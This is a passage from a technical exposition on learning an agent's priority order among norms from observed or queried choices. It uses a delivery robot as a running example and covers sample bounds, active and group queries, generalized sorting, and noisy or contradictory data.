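To recover the full order, the observer must see a suitable comparison for every pair of norms adjacent in that order. Suppose there are ten norms, each case is a conflict between two of them with the other eight indifferent, and all 45 pairs are equally likely. The observer must then see a case for each of the nine adjacent pairs.

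At the start, nine of the 45 pairs would be useful, so the first useful case takes 45/9 = 5 cases on average. The next takes 45/8, then 45/7, and so on until only one pair is missing, which takes another 45. The average total is

45 × (1/9 + 1/8 + … + 1/2 + 1) ≈ 127 cases.

Probability textbooks call this the coupon collector's problem, after people who buy cereal boxes to complete a set of coupons. Collecting the last few items takes most of the time. Here the last three pairs take 82.5 of the 127 cases on average. To be 95 percent sure of seeing all nine pairs, the observer needs 231 cases.

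With n norms, the average number of cases is n(n − 1)/2 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1)), which is 11 for four norms, 674 for twenty and about 5,490 for fifty.

Even if no pair repeats, an observer who can't choose the pairs usually has to see almost all of them to determine a ranking. *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons* (Jamieson and Nowak, 2011) gives a formula for the probability that a random selection of different pairs is enough. The paper mainly studies items whose positions in space limit the possible rankings, but the formula also applies when there are enough dimensions for every ranking to be possible. For ten items in that case, 40 of the 45 pairs determine the ranking with a probability of 31 percent, and 44 pairs with a probability of 80 percent. An observer who can choose the pairs needs only about n log₂ n comparisons for n items, or about 33 for ten.

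Real conflicts are unlikely to be spread evenly over the pairs. Suppose one adjacent pair accounts for one conflict in a thousand, and the other eight are as common as before. The average wait rises from 127 conflicts to just over 1,000, nearly all of it spent waiting for the rare pair. If three adjacent pairs are each that rare, it rises to more than 1,800.

Most situations may also contain no conflict. If one delivery in a hundred contains a conflict, observing the 127 conflicts takes about 12,700 deliveries, and waiting for the single rare pair takes about 100,000. A robot that makes 50 deliveries a day would need eight and a half months to observe the 127 conflicts and about five and a half years to observe the rare pair.

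Masked conflicts can further increase the number of cases needed. Suppose that in each case every norm has an even chance of being indifferent and otherwise favours either option with equal probability. A case reveals the order of the top two norms if they favour different options, which has probability 1/8. For the lowest of nine adjacent pairs, the eight higher norms must also be indifferent, so the probability falls to 1/8 × 1/256 = 1/2,048. On average, the observer therefore needs eight cases to learn the order of the top pair and 2,048 to learn the order of the bottom pair.

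### Good predictions from a wrong order

In that last example, the counting bound still guarantees that 181 cases are enough for 90 percent accuracy with 95 percent confidence. Yet after 181 cases the observer has only about an 8 percent chance of having seen the comparison needed to rank the bottom two norms.

The two results are compatible because an order with one adjacent pair of norms reversed mispredicts exactly the choices that would show which of the two ranks higher. If such choices make up a share p of all cases, the error rate is p and the reversal is corrected after 1/p cases on average. A reversed pair that causes one error in 2,048 predictions therefore remains for 2,048 cases on average, and checking overall accuracy is unlikely to reveal it.

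With ten norms and all 45 two-norm conflicts equally likely, each pair that an order reverses lowers its accuracy by 1/45, or about 2.2 percentage points. An order with four reversed pairs is therefore still more than 91 percent accurate. A test that requires 90 percent accuracy would accept all 649 orders with at most four reversed pairs, although only one of them is the agent's order.

To exclude the other 648, the observer could demand an error rate below 1/45, since every wrong order has an error rate of at least 1/45. The counting bound then gives about 815 cases, while the direct calculation showed that 231 are enough for 95 percent confidence. The counting bound is higher because it adds up the chances that each of 3.6 million orders will fit the data, as if these were separate risks. But whenever a wrong order fits the data, so does at least one of the nine orders made by swapping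 two adjacent norms in the true order, so the observer needs to add up only those nine chances.

These bounds therefore serve different purposes. The 181 cases protect against frequent errors for any mix of situations, as long as the mix stays the same. Learning the priority in one particular conflict, such as safety against traffic signals, depends on how often the data contain a case that could settle it. If such a case occurs once in 10,000 deliveries, a log of 5,000 deliveries has a 61 percent chance of containing none.

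### Counting mistakes instead of cases

Another guarantee holds no matter where the cases come from. Suppose the learner predicts each choice before seeing it and revises its order only when the prediction is wrong. Riggle reports that with Recursive Constraint Demotion, the greedy algorithm from linguistics, such a learner makes at most n(n − 1)/2 mistakes for n norms, or 45 for ten.

This limit follows from the way the algorithm assigns norms to levels. All norms start at the top level. After each mistake, the learner adds the new ranking statement to its list and runs the algorithm again. The new statement never moves a norm up, and it moves at least one norm down because the old levels did not satisfy it. But the agent's highest norm always stays at the top level, its second norm can drop by at most one level, and so on, up to n − 1 levels for the last norm. The total number of drops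 is therefore at most 0 + 1 + … + (n − 1) = n(n − 1)/2.

A learner can do better by predicting each choice between two options by a majority vote of all the remaining orders. Every mistake then eliminates at least half of them, so ten norms allow at most 21 mistakes. However, this takes more computation, because the learner has to count or sample the remaining orders before each prediction. Riggle notes that no method can guarantee fewer mistakes than the VC dimension, which is nine for ten norms. If nine conflicts can be resolved in every possible combination, some agent will contradict all nine of the learner's predictions.

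A mistake bound is useful when situations change unpredictably, because it holds even if an adversary picks the cases. But it doesn't limit how late a mistake can come. The robot's observer might make 44 mistakes in the first month and the last one ten years later, when two rules conflict for the first time. A long run without mistakes also doesn't show that the learned order is right, since the learner may have faced only easy cases.

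### When the data list only the chosen options

Sometimes the observer knows what the agent chose but not what it rejected. For example, a car manufacturer may have a record of every car it sold but not the other models each customer considered. Without the rejected options, the observer can't derive any ranking statements and needs a further assumption.

*The complexity of unsupervised learning of lexicographic preferences* (Fargier, Gimenez and colleagues, 2022) assumes that customers share one preference order and are never more likely to choose a lower-ranked option than a higher-ranked one. They may still buy something other than their favourite, for example because of an advertisement or because the favourite is out of stock. The learner looks for the order that ranks the purchased options as high as possible on average.

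When every attribute has two values, the learner can solve the problem by counting how often each attribute had its more popular value and ranking the attributes by these counts. Suppose the assumption holds for the robot, and it keeps the safety rule on 99 percent of trips, the traffic rule on 97 percent, the punctuality rule on 90 percent and the quiet rule on 70 percent. The learned order is then S, T, P, Q.

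If S outranks T, a trip that keeps S and breaks T ranks above an otherwise identical trip that breaks S and keeps T. Under the assumption, the robot therefore chooses the first trip at least as often as the second. Trips that keep both rules or break both add equally to the counts for S and T, so the robot must keep S at least as often as T.

Fargier and colleagues prove that the number of examples required grows only with the logarithm of the number of attributes n. Their bound is of the order of

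(1/ε²) × (ln 1/δ + ln v + ln(n + 1)) × v⁴,

where v is the largest number of values that any attribute can have. The number of attributes has little effect because the learner only has to estimate how common each value is, and one sample can serve for all these estimates at once.

The constants are again large. For ten two-valued attributes, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula in the proof gives about 12,200 examples, once we restore a factor of two omitted from a standard inequality. For a hundred attributes, it gives about 16,200, only a third more.

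These figures cannot be compared with the 181 cases for observed comparisons, because ε has a different meaning here. It is the average number of places by which the chosen options rank lower in the learned order than in the true one, divided by the total number of options. Ten two-valued attributes give 1,024 options, so ε = 0.1 allows the chosen options to rank about 102 places too low on average.

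This measure also barely penalizes mistakes in the order of the lower attributes. Reversing the bottom two of the ten moves no option by more than one place, a loss of less than 0.1 percent. The measure suits a website designed to show customers attractive cars near the top of the page, but it is a poor standard for somebody who wants to know how a robot ranks its last two rules.

For norms, the main difficulty is the assumption about probabilities, which implies that the agent could have chosen any combination of kept and broken rules. In practice, most combinations are unavailable on any given trip. In a town with almost no cobbled streets, the robot will keep the rule about quiet on nearly every trip, even if it would break that rule to save one minute. An observer who ranks the rules by how often the robot keeps them would then put quiet at or near the top, and more trips in the same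 town would only make the observer more confident of the mistake.

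## Choosing which conflicts to ask about

An observer who waits for conflicts to arise may wait years for the one that shows how the agent ranks the last undecided pair of norms. A learner can instead present conflicts to the agent, for example on a test track or in a questionnaire. Each conflict chosen this way is a query, and choosing queries well saves a lot of time.

### How few queries can be enough

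Each query has two possible answers, so k queries have at most 2ᵏ different sequences of answers. The learner can't distinguish two orders that produce the same sequence, so telling all n! orders apart requires 2ᵏ to be at least n!, which means at least log₂(n!) queries. Five norms have 120 orders, more than 2⁶ = 64, so six queries can't always be enough and the minimum is 7. For ten norms the minimum is 22. Haeupler, Hladík and colleagues (2024), in *Fast and Simple Sorting Using Partial Information*, note that the average number of queries over all orders can be below this limit by at most a constant, and that choosing queries at random doesn't avoid the limit.

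Asking about two norms at a time comes close to this minimum. In binary insertion, the learner builds a ranked list one norm at a time. It compares each new norm with the one in the middle of the list, then with the one in the middle of the half where it belongs, and so on. The tenth norm has ten possible places in a list of nine, so placing it takes at most four queries. Merge insertion, a more elaborate method from the 1950s, never takes more than 7 queries for five norms or 22 for ten.

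| Norms | Queries to confirm a known order | Minimum to find an unknown order | Binary insertion, at most | Random two-norm conflicts, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 11 |
| 5 | 4 | 7 | 8 | 21 |
| 10 | 9 | 22 | 25 | 127 |
| 20 | 19 | 62 | 69 | 674 |

Confirming a priority order takes fewer questions than finding one because the learner already knows which pairs to ask about. Someone who wants to check the published order of a company's ten principles needs to ask only about the nine adjacent pairs. Learning from random conflicts takes many questions because most of them concern pairs whose ranking the learner could already work out.

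A published order that is nearly right is also a good starting point. The learner can go down the list, comparing each norm with the one just above it and moving it up until the norm above outranks it. For ten norms, this takes at most 9 queries plus one for each pair that is in the wrong order in the published list, so at most 12 if there are three such pairs.

All these figures are for an order that stays the same in every situation. Booth and colleagues also calculate how many queries are needed when the order of the lower attributes may depend on the values of the higher ones, as with the shopper who ranks colour differently for laptops and desktops. For ten two-valued attributes, the number rises from about 22 to about 747.

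### Setting one group of norms against another

A query can involve more than two norms. Booth and colleagues describe a method that extends *Learning lexicographic orders* (Dombi, Imreh and Vincze, 2007). The learner offers one option that half of the norms favour and one that the other half favour. The highest-priority norm determines the choice, so the answer shows which half contains it. The learner then splits that half, and continues until a single norm is left. To find the next norm in the order, it repeats the process with the remaining norms, using options that tie on the one already found.

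For the delivery robot, whose true order is S, T, P, Q, this takes four queries:

| Query | The robot's choice | What the learner infers | Orders left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endanger somebody and run a light, or be late and noisy | Late and noisy | S or T is highest | 12 |
| Block a fire exit that people need, or run a light | Runs the light | S is highest | 6 |
| Run a light, or be late and noisy (nobody in danger) | Late and noisy | T is second | 2 |
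| Be noisy, or be late (nobody in danger, no light to run) | Noisy | P is third, Q is last | 1 |

A different order might require a fifth query. If the robot had run the light in the third query, that choice would have narrowed second place only to P or Q. The learner would then have needed one query to determine which came second and another to rank the last two norms. Booth and colleagues give the total as log₂(n!), which ignores the rounding up whenever a group doesn't split evenly. With rounding, the method needs at most 5 queries for four norms and 25 for ten, the same as binary insertion.

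Group queries have an advantage when the learner cares mainly about the top of the order. Finding the highest of 20 norms takes 19 pairwise queries, because each of the other norms has to rank below another norm in at least one query. It takes at most five group queries, and 15 are enough to find the top three in order.

The options in a conflict can also differ on norms other than the ones being compared. In the second query, the learner already knew that the highest norm was S or T, so one of these two would decide the choice whatever P and Q favoured. The options need to tie only on norms that the learner has already placed.

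The disadvantage is that the method relies heavily on the agent having a strict order. Suppose the robot uses the weights 10, 4, 3 and 2 for S, T, P and Q. In the third query, being late and noisy has a total weight of 5 and running the light has a weight of 4, so the robot runs the light. The learner goes on to infer the order S, P, T, Q, which implies that the robot would run a light merely to be on time. It never does that, because lateness alone has a weight of only 3. Queries about single pairs are safer for an agent that may not have a strict order. Here they would have given S, T, P, Q, which is right about every conflict between two norms and wrong only when lower norms together outweigh a higher one.

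### Continuing from partial data

A learner often has some observed choices before it asks anything. It should then choose a query that splits the orders consistent with those choices as evenly as possible, so that either answer rules out about half of them.

The earlier example with nine remaining orders came from two statements: S outranks Q, and S or T outranks both P and Q. The possible pair queries differ a lot in value:

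| Query | Orders left after one answer or the other |
|---|---|
| P against Q | 5 or 4 |
| S against T | 6 or 3 |
| T against P | 6 or 3 |
| T against Q | 6 or 3 |
| S against P | 8 or 1 |
| S against Q | 9 or 0 |

The learner should first ask about P against Q. If the robot puts P above Q and then S above T, three orders remain. If it then puts T above P, only S, T, P, Q remains. Some of the other orders take a fourth query, and no plan can avoid this, because three answers can distinguish at most eight orders. Safety against punctuality is a poor first query, even though it sounds like the most important one, because eight of the nine orders agree on it.

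Sometimes no query splits the remaining orders evenly. If the learner knows only that P outranks Q, and a third norm could go anywhere, three orders remain and every useful query splits them two to one. According to the 1/3–2/3 conjecture, which dates from the 1960s, the best query never splits the orders less evenly than this. If the known facts are all rankings of pairs and more than one order remains, some comparison should leave between a third and two thirds of the orders, whatever the answer.

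Nobody has proved this in general. From 1995, the best general guarantee was that some comparison leaves at least 27.6 percent of the orders after either answer. Aires, Chan and colleagues improved it very slightly in *Breaking the Infinite Barrier in the 1/3–2/3 Conjecture* (2026). Improvement was difficult because 27.6 percent is the best possible for an infinite arrangement in which each item is unranked only against its two neighbours. Any proof of a better guarantee therefore had to use the fact that the list is finite.

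The position is much better for short lists of norms. *Balance Constants, Majority Cycles, and the Gold Partition Conjecture through Fourteen Elements* (Gupta, 2026) confirms the conjecture by computer for every partial order on up to fourteen items, including about 1.3 trillion on fourteen items alone. The paper also verifies a stronger property, which concerns the next two comparisons. This property implies that when T orders remain, a learner needs at most log T comparisons, with the logarithm taken to base 1.618. With 1,000 orders left, the learner needs at least 10 comparisons in the worst case and at most 14.

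Uneven splits are also mostly a problem in the last stages. Aires (2026), in *Proof of the Kahn–Saks Conjecture*, proved that if no two items in a large enough group have a known order, some comparison splits the remaining orders almost exactly in half. The same holds if a single item is still unranked against enough others.

These results don't cover either-or statements, which data about norms usually include. When the data include them, the remaining orders form an antimatroid, the structure described earlier. Eppstein (2013), in *Antimatroids and Balanced Pairs*, conjectured that a split between one third and two thirds exists here too, and checked this by computer for up to six elements.

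He also shows that sets of orders without this structure can require far more queries. Suppose an engineer is certain that a published order of ten norms is right, except that one adjacent pair may be reversed. Only ten orders are possible, and four queries would be enough to find the right one if each ruled out about half of those remaining. But a query about one adjacent pair tests only that pair, so if the published order is right, the engineer has to ask about all nine. Group queries don't help, because any one comparison can settle only one adjacent pair.

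Observed choices can never leave exactly this set of orders, because if they leave both the first pair and the last pair open, they also leave open the order with both pairs reversed. Berendsohn (2025) proved that this structure, an antimatroid, lets the learner find the true order with a number of comparisons proportional to the logarithm of the number of remaining orders. This result bounds the total number of comparisons, although nobody has shown that each comparison can be chosen to split the remaining orders in a balanced way.

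Berendsohn's method is close to the greedy algorithm for building an order from ranking statements. Where that algorithm would put several norms on one level, the learner instead asks the agent which of them ranks highest, places that one, crosses out the statements it explains, and adds any newly available norms. A data structure keeps track of earlier answers so that the learner doesn't repeat comparisons. Haeupler and colleagues developed this approach earlier for data that consist only of pairwise rankings.

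The basic method can use about one comparison per norm even when almost the whole order is already known. To avoid this, Berendsohn first finds norms whose relative order the data already determine, sorts the others, and then merges the two lists. He also covers the linguists' elementary ranking conditions, so the result applies directly to ranking statements about norms.

"Proportional" allows for a constant factor, which matters when the list is short. For ten norms, a computer can count the remaining orders using their possible top sets, of which there are at most 1,024, and each time pick the question that splits those orders most evenly. Berendsohn's method becomes useful when the list is too long for counting. For pairwise data, Haeupler and colleagues also have a version that stops once it has found the top k items in order, which suits a learner that doesn't need the ranking of the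 minor norms.

### When some pairs cannot conflict

So far the learner could ask about any pair of norms. If some pairs never conflict, it faces the generalized sorting problem, in which it has a conflict graph with n norms and m lines and may ask only about pairs joined by a line. The standard version assumes, as mentioned earlier, that a line joins every two norms that are adjacent in the true order.

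The promise is stronger than it looks. Suppose rules that protect people conflict only with rules about getting the work done, and vice versa. Then the promise holds only if the true order alternates between the two kinds throughout. The learner also can't check the promise beforehand, because it depends on the order the learner is trying to find.

When the promise holds, the obvious method is to ask about all m lines, which may number nearly n²/2. Huang, Kannan and Khanna showed in 2011 that about n^1.5 queries are enough, ignoring logarithmic factors. Roughly, their algorithm finds the order in stretches of about √n items, using about n queries for each.

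Kuszmaul and Narayanan reduced this bound to about √(mn) in 2021, which is much lower when there are few lines. With 1,000 items and 10,000 lines, the older bound is about 32,000 questions, more than asking about every line, while the newer one is about 3,200. Their method predicts the direction of each line from the majority of the orders still possible, then tests randomly chosen lines. Each wrong prediction rules out at least half of those orders, so there can be at most log₂(n!) wrong predictions. Once a long run of tests finds no mistake, few predictions can be wrong, and another algorithm corrects those with few questions.

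*Generalized Sorting via Four-Cycles* (Behnezhad and Ferrante, November 2026) lowered the bound to about n^(4/3) for all graphs. Its algorithm infers more from each wrong prediction. Suppose A and B can each conflict with both C and D, and the algorithm predicts that A and B outrank C and D. It asks about B and C and finds that C actually outranks B. It then confirms that A outranks C and that B outranks D. The order must be A, C, B, D, so the algorithm doesn't need to ask about A and D.

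Settling four lines with three queries saves only one query, but in a graph with many lines, a typical line belongs to many such groups of four. If each norm has about d lines, asking about all the lines at both ends of a wrongly predicted line takes about 2d queries and settles on the order of d³/n others. The total is about n²/d queries, which is at most n^(4/3) when d is at least n^(2/3). For sparser graphs, Kuszmaul and Narayanan's method already stays within the same limit. Much of the proof deals with uneven graphs, where some lines belong to very few groups of four and the algorithm has to set them aside for later.

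These bounds are useful for long lists. For twenty norms, n^(4/3) with its logarithmic factor is about 235 even if the hidden constant is 1, while there are only 190 pairs to ask about. An older result that Kuszmaul and Narayanan cite is more useful for ranking a company's principles. If only q pairs cannot conflict, a number of queries proportional to (n + q) log n is enough, so a few such pairs add little to the number of queries needed.

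### When only part of the order is recoverable

If the promise fails, the learner can still find the direction of every line, which is all that such conflicts could ever reveal. *Sorting with constraints* (Manas, 2025) shows that the number of questions needed depends on how the missing pairs cluster. Its bound is proportional to n × ω × log n, where ω is the size of the largest group of norms in which no two can conflict. Eight prohibitions that the robot can always satisfy together by stopping account for 28 missing pairs and make ω at least 8. If the same number of missing pairs were scattered so that no three norms were all unable to conflict with each other, ω would be 2.

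The method adds norms one at a time. For each new norm, it searches those already processed for a pivot, a norm that outranks a sizable fraction of the others and ranks below another sizable fraction. If the new norm outranks the pivot, it also outranks everything below the pivot, so one answer determines how the new norm ranks against many others. Large clusters make good pivots scarce because the norms within a cluster may have no known ranking.

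Sometimes the agent itself has no complete order. A company may rank safety above everything else but never have decided between punctuality and quiet. *Algorithms for the Generalized Poset Sorting Problem* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) allows "neither" as a third answer to a query. The number of queries then grows with the width k, the size of the largest group of items that the agent leaves unranked among themselves. The learner needs about nk queries when every pair can be compared, and about nk² are enough when the possible comparisons are random. "Neither" answers increase the number of queries because they seldom imply anything about other pairs, whereas definite rankings can be chained together.

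Jiang and colleagues also consider queries with different costs, which is usual with machines. A simulated conflict may cost pennies, while a day on a test track may cost thousands. They compare the learner's total cost with the cost of confirming the true order, and show that with W different prices the ratio grows no faster than about n^(1 − 1/(2W)), or n^(3/4) with two prices. The approach is roughly to make the cheap comparisons first, because their answers can make many of the expensive ones unnecessary.

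### Putting the question to a real agent

A conflict between only two norms is harder to set up than to describe. For example, taking the cobbled lane to save time may also mean passing more pedestrians. But the options only need to violate the other norms equally, even if they don't satisfy them. If the faster of two routes also saves battery, the robot can start with a lower charge on that route. If one route passes three pedestrians, the learner can place three on the other.

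The learner also has to rule out any option that avoids the conflict by breaking a lower norm, such as stopping and being late. The researcher can exclude such options in a questionnaire, but then the agent has to decide a case it would normally avoid.

When a clean conflict is impossible, the learner should at least work out beforehand what each answer would show. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) reproduces a question from a study of kidney allocation. Patient A works 10 hours a week, has three elderly dependents and has waited five years. Patient B works 30 hours a week, has no dependents and has waited one year. Both would gain 25 years of life. If longer working hours count in a patient's favour and the person answering has a strict order, choosing B shows that working hours outrank both dependents and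 waiting time, while choosing A shows only that at least one of those two outranks working hours.

Answers about invented conflicts may also differ from what the agent would choose if it faced them. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023) distinguishes revealed preferences, which people show by what they choose, from stated ones. It also has the learner generate new questions instead of picking them from a fixed pool, which makes it much easier to find a conflict that splits the remaining orders well. But the freer the learner is to invent cases, the further they may be from anything the agent has faced. Someone who says they would let a patient wait, for example, might choose differently if they had to tell the patient.

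The learner can test whether the agent's answers match its behaviour by including some conflicts that the agent has already decided in practice. If the answers disagree with the record, the rest of the questionnaire is poor evidence about behaviour. If they agree, the evidence is better but may still be weak. An agent whose answers differ from its behaviour in a quarter of such conflicts still has about a 6 percent chance of matching the record in ten out of ten.

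People may also work out what they think while they answer. Keswani and colleagues simulated agents whose preferences changed after the first few questions, and compared adaptive questioning with questions chosen at random. With few features to weigh, one of the two adaptive methods recovered quickly and soon did better than random questions. With many features and a drastic change, both adaptive methods did no better than random questions, and sometimes did worse, because they kept choosing questions based on answers that no longer held. Adaptive questioning also lost its advantage when the learner's model was badly wrong, for example when it assumed that the agent used a weighted sum of features but the agent followed a decision tree.

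A learner that asks only about pairs whose ranking is still open cannot discover that a person's choices don't follow a priority order, because either answer fits at least one remaining order. It would infer a complete and consistent ranking of ten norms even from someone who answered by tossing a coin. To detect this, the learner must also ask about some pairs whose ranking the earlier answers already imply. With five such queries, a coin-tosser would contradict the implied ranking at least once about 97 percent of the time.

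## Learning from choices that contain errors

Most agents' choices fall somewhere between perfect consistency and pure chance. The delivery robot may follow its order on nearly every trip but occasionally take a wrong turn because its camera misidentifies a street, and a person may answer a question carelessly. An error here is a choice that goes against the agent's own order. Recording a choice wrongly has the same effect.

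### What a single wrong choice does

Suppose an observer sees the robot settle each of the six possible conflicts between two of its rules once, and one of the six choices is wrong. The effect depends on how far apart the two rules are in the true order, S, T, P, Q:

| Wrong choice | Do the choices contradict each other? | Orders that explain the most choices |
|---|---|---|
| P over T | No | S, P, T, Q (all six) |
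| P over S | Yes | S, T, P, Q; T, P, S, Q; P, S, T, Q (five each) |
| Q over S | Yes | S, T, P, Q (five) |

Suppose an observer sees one choice for every pair of norms, and exactly one of those choices is wrong. If the two norms in that choice are adjacent in the priority order, the observer can't detect the error and learns their order in reverse. If one norm stands between them, the observer can tell that the choices are inconsistent, but not which of three is wrong. If two or more norms stand between them, the observer can identify the error, because reversing that choice is the only single change that restores consistency. Ten norms form 45 pairs, of which nine are adjacent, eight have one norm in between, and 28 are further apart, so the observer can correct most single errors.

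Gui and Shen (2026), in *How Much Does One Wrong Answer Cost?*, give a general formula for how much one wrong answer distorts the inferred order. If the observer picks at random among the orders closest to the data, the error about P and T leaves one pair reversed, the error about P and S leaves an average of 4/3 pairs reversed, and the error about Q and S leaves none.

The greedy algorithm fails to find an order exactly when the statements contradict each other. The observer can then drop one statement at a time to see which deletions let it succeed. If the algorithm does find an order, the data may still contain an error. To find where an error could go unnoticed, the observer reverses a single statement and runs the algorithm again. If some order still fits, nothing else in the data supports the original choice, so that choice is worth repeating.

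A wrong choice that sets one norm against several can distort the learned order more. Suppose a faulty camera leads the robot down a quiet street where it endangers somebody, runs a light and arrives late. The observer concludes that Q outranks S, T and P. If the data contain no other evidence about Q, the greedy algorithm puts Q at the top. The single error then reverses three pairs without causing a contradiction.

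Errors are also harder to notice when a learner asks only about pairs whose order earlier answers don't settle, because no answer can then contradict the others. For example, suppose the learner has ranked nine norms correctly and is using binary insertion to place a tenth, which actually outranks them all. It compares the new norm with the fifth on the list and gets a wrong answer. It then compares the new norm only with those in the lower half and puts it sixth, so this one error reverses five pairs.

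Gui and Shen analyse quicksort, which compares one norm with all the others, splits them into those ranked above it and those ranked below it, and repeats this within each part. A wrong comparison between two norms that are d places apart in the true order reverses d pairs of norms. For ten norms, their results imply that each wrong comparison reverses 2.7 pairs on average when errors are rare.

A few extra questions can catch the larger mistakes. In binary insertion, a single wrong answer leaves the new norm right next to the norm that the agent wrongly compared it with. The learner can therefore compare each new norm with the ones two places above and two places below. In the example, the agent would say that the new norm outranks the fourth on the list, which contradicts its position. This check doesn't catch an error that reversed only one pair.

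### Repeating the question

If errors occur independently each time, the agent may get a conflict wrong on one occasion and right on the next, so the learner can repeat the question and go with the majority. Suppose the agent errs one time in ten, and the learner wants to confirm an order of ten norms. It asks about each of the nine adjacent pairs seven times. The majority is wrong about a pair only if at least four of the seven answers are wrong, which has probability

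35 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9³ + 21 × 0.1⁵ × 0.9² + 7 × 0.1⁶ × 0.9 + 0.1⁷ ≈ 0.0027.

The probability that all nine majorities are right is (1 − 0.0027)⁹, or about 97.6 percent. So 63 answers confirm a correct order with better than 95 percent confidence, while five repeats of each pair would give only 92.6 percent. A wrong order has at least one adjacent pair reversed, so it can pass the same test only if the majority is wrong about that pair, which happens at most 0.27 percent of the time.

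The learner can save answers by stopping as soon as one answer is far enough ahead of the other. With an error rate p, an answer that leads by m is wrong with probability 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵐ). At p = 0.1, a lead of three is wrong once in 730 times. Gu and Xu (2023), in *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting*, calculate how many answers this takes on average. The table shows what the two methods need to confirm ten norms with at least 95 percent confidence:

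| Error rate | Fixed repeats per pair | Total answers | Lead at which to stop | Average total answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | 45 | 2 | 20 |
| 10% | 7 | 63 | 3 | 34 |
| 20% | 15 | 135 | 4 | 60 |
| 30% | 37 | 333 | 7 | 157 |
| 40% | 157 | 1,413 | 13 | 579 |

As the error rate approaches one half, the number of repeats needed grows with the inverse square of the gap between them. Raising the error rate from 30 to 40 percent halves the gap and roughly quadruples the fixed number of repeats. At 45 percent, each pair would need about 640 repeats. A learner that doesn't know the error rate can estimate it from how often two answers to the same question disagree. With a 10 percent error rate, they disagree 18 percent of the time.

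Binary insertion finds an unknown order of ten norms in at most 25 comparisons. Suppose the agent errs one time in ten, and the learner repeats each comparison until one answer has come up three more times than the other. The learner then gets the whole order right with probability at least 96.6 percent and needs at most 94 answers on average.

For long lists, Gu and Xu prove that the best possible number of answers is close to

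(1/I(p) + 1/((1 − 2p) log₂((1 − p)/p))) × n log₂ n,

where I(p) = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the information in one answer, measured in bits. Roughly, 1/I(p) is the cost of finding the order, and the rest is the cost of making sure of the adjacent pairs. With an error rate of 10 percent, the sum in brackets is 1.88 + 0.39, or about 2.28, so the learner needs slightly more than twice as many answers as it would from an agent that never errs. At 40 percent, it needs about 43 times as many. Methods that only insert one norm at a time can't reach this limit, because they need at least 2.67 × n log₂ n answers at an error rate of 10 percent.

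### Errors that recur every time

Repeating a question doesn't help if the agent makes the same error whenever it faces the same conflict. A deterministic program does this, and so may a person who remembers their last answer. The learner then has only one answer per pair, which makes 45 answers for ten norms. With an error rate of 10 percent, the nine answers about pairs adjacent in the true order are all correct with probability 0.9⁹, or 39 percent. If one of them is wrong, swapping that pair gives an order that fits the 45 answers better than the true one. So if all orders are equally likely beforehand, no method can recover the true order more than 39 percent of the time.

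The learner can still put every norm near its true place. In *An Optimal Sorting Algorithm for Persistent Random Comparison Faults*, Geissmann, Leucci and colleagues (2025) prove that the largest displacement, the number of places an item ends up from its true position, must grow at least in proportion to log n, and the sum of all displacements at least in proportion to n. Their algorithm reaches both limits in time proportional to n log n if every pair has the same error rate and that rate is below 1/4. It inserts items in batches that double the length of the list, and re-sorts the list locally after each batch so that small displacements don't build up.

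Braverman and Mossel (2007), in *Noisy sorting without resampling*, had already shown that the most likely order is about equally close to the truth, and that a computer can find it in polynomial time. But Geissmann and colleagues calculate that the guaranteed running time is n raised to a power above 110,000, which would be far too slow in practice.

When the list of norms is short, the learner's practical remedy is to vary the conflict instead of repeating it. It can test traffic signals against punctuality at a different crossing, or reword the question, in the hope that the agent won't make the same error again. It should also repeat some questions word for word. If the identical versions always get the same answer but the altered ones sometimes don't, the errors are recurring ones.

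Sometimes the learner gets objections rather than answers. For example, an engineer might show a company a complete ranking of its principles, and an employee might reply that two of them are in the wrong order. Alon, Moran and Moran (2026), in *Sorting from Counterexamples*, prove that if up to k objections are false, the best method takes a number of rounds proportional to n log n + nk, so each false objection adds on the order of n rounds.

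A learner that could predict each pair separately, without combining the predictions into an order, would lose only a constant number of rounds per false objection. But majority predictions may form a cycle, which no order can match. If the orders S-T-P, T-P-S and P-S-T are equally plausible, two of the three put S above T, two put T above P, and two put P above S. Alon and colleagues avoid cycles by averaging the positions of the norms instead of taking a vote on each pair. An objection only reduces the weight of the orders it contradicts, so a false one can't eliminate the true order.

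### Fitting an order to contradictory choices

An observer who has only a log of past behaviour can't ask for a choice to be repeated. If no order fits every choice in the log, the natural aim is to find the order that conflicts with the fewest. This is also the most likely order if errors are independent and every choice has the same chance, below one half, of being an error. At an error rate of 10 percent, each additional choice that fits an order makes the data nine times as probable under that order.

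Schmitt and Martignon prove that this problem is NP-complete. They also prove that, unless P = NP, no efficient method can keep the number of wrong predictions within any constant factor of the minimum.

A small example shows where the difficulty comes from. Suppose three choices indicate that Q outranks S, T and P respectively, while two others indicate that S or T outranks Q and that T or P outranks Q. Each norm placed above Q contradicts one of the first three choices, so the aim is to satisfy both either-or statements with as few norms above Q as possible. Placing only T above Q satisfies both, so the order T, Q, S, P gets only one choice wrong. With many norms and many either-or statements, this becomes the hitting set problem, which asks for the smallest group that includes at least one member of every set on a list. Computer scientists have proved that even approximate solutions are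 hard to find.

The problem is NP-complete even if every conflict involves only two norms. Each choice is then an arrow from the norm that prevailed to the other, and the task is to remove as few arrows as possible so that no cycle remains.

For contradictory data, Schmitt and Martignon use a greedy method. At each step, it adds the norm that decides the fewest remaining choices wrongly to the order, then removes every choice that norm decides, rightly or wrongly. With n norms, it gets at most n times as many choices wrong as the best order does. In the small example, S, T and P each decide one choice wrongly and Q decides two, so the method must break a tie between S, T and P. If it starts with T, it finds the best order, but if it starts with S, it gets two choices wrong.

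The greedy method's worst case is not much better than the guarantee. In an example with six attributes and six choices, the greedy method gets all six wrong, while the best order gets only two wrong. No order could explain those two, because some attribute favours the rejected option and none favours the chosen one. If the observer removes them first, the greedy method explains the other four. Removing such choices first is sensible with any log, although it doesn't make the general problem easy.

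Take-the-best also counts the choices that a higher norm decides. It can fail even when some order explains every choice, as it did with the robot's three trips.

For a short list, the observer can find the best order exactly. The number of choices that a norm decides wrongly depends on which norms rank above it, but not on their order. A computer can therefore find the smallest number of errors for each possible top set by adding one norm at a time, much as it would count the remaining orders. This takes 5,120 steps from one set to the next for ten norms and about ten million for twenty, which is still quick.

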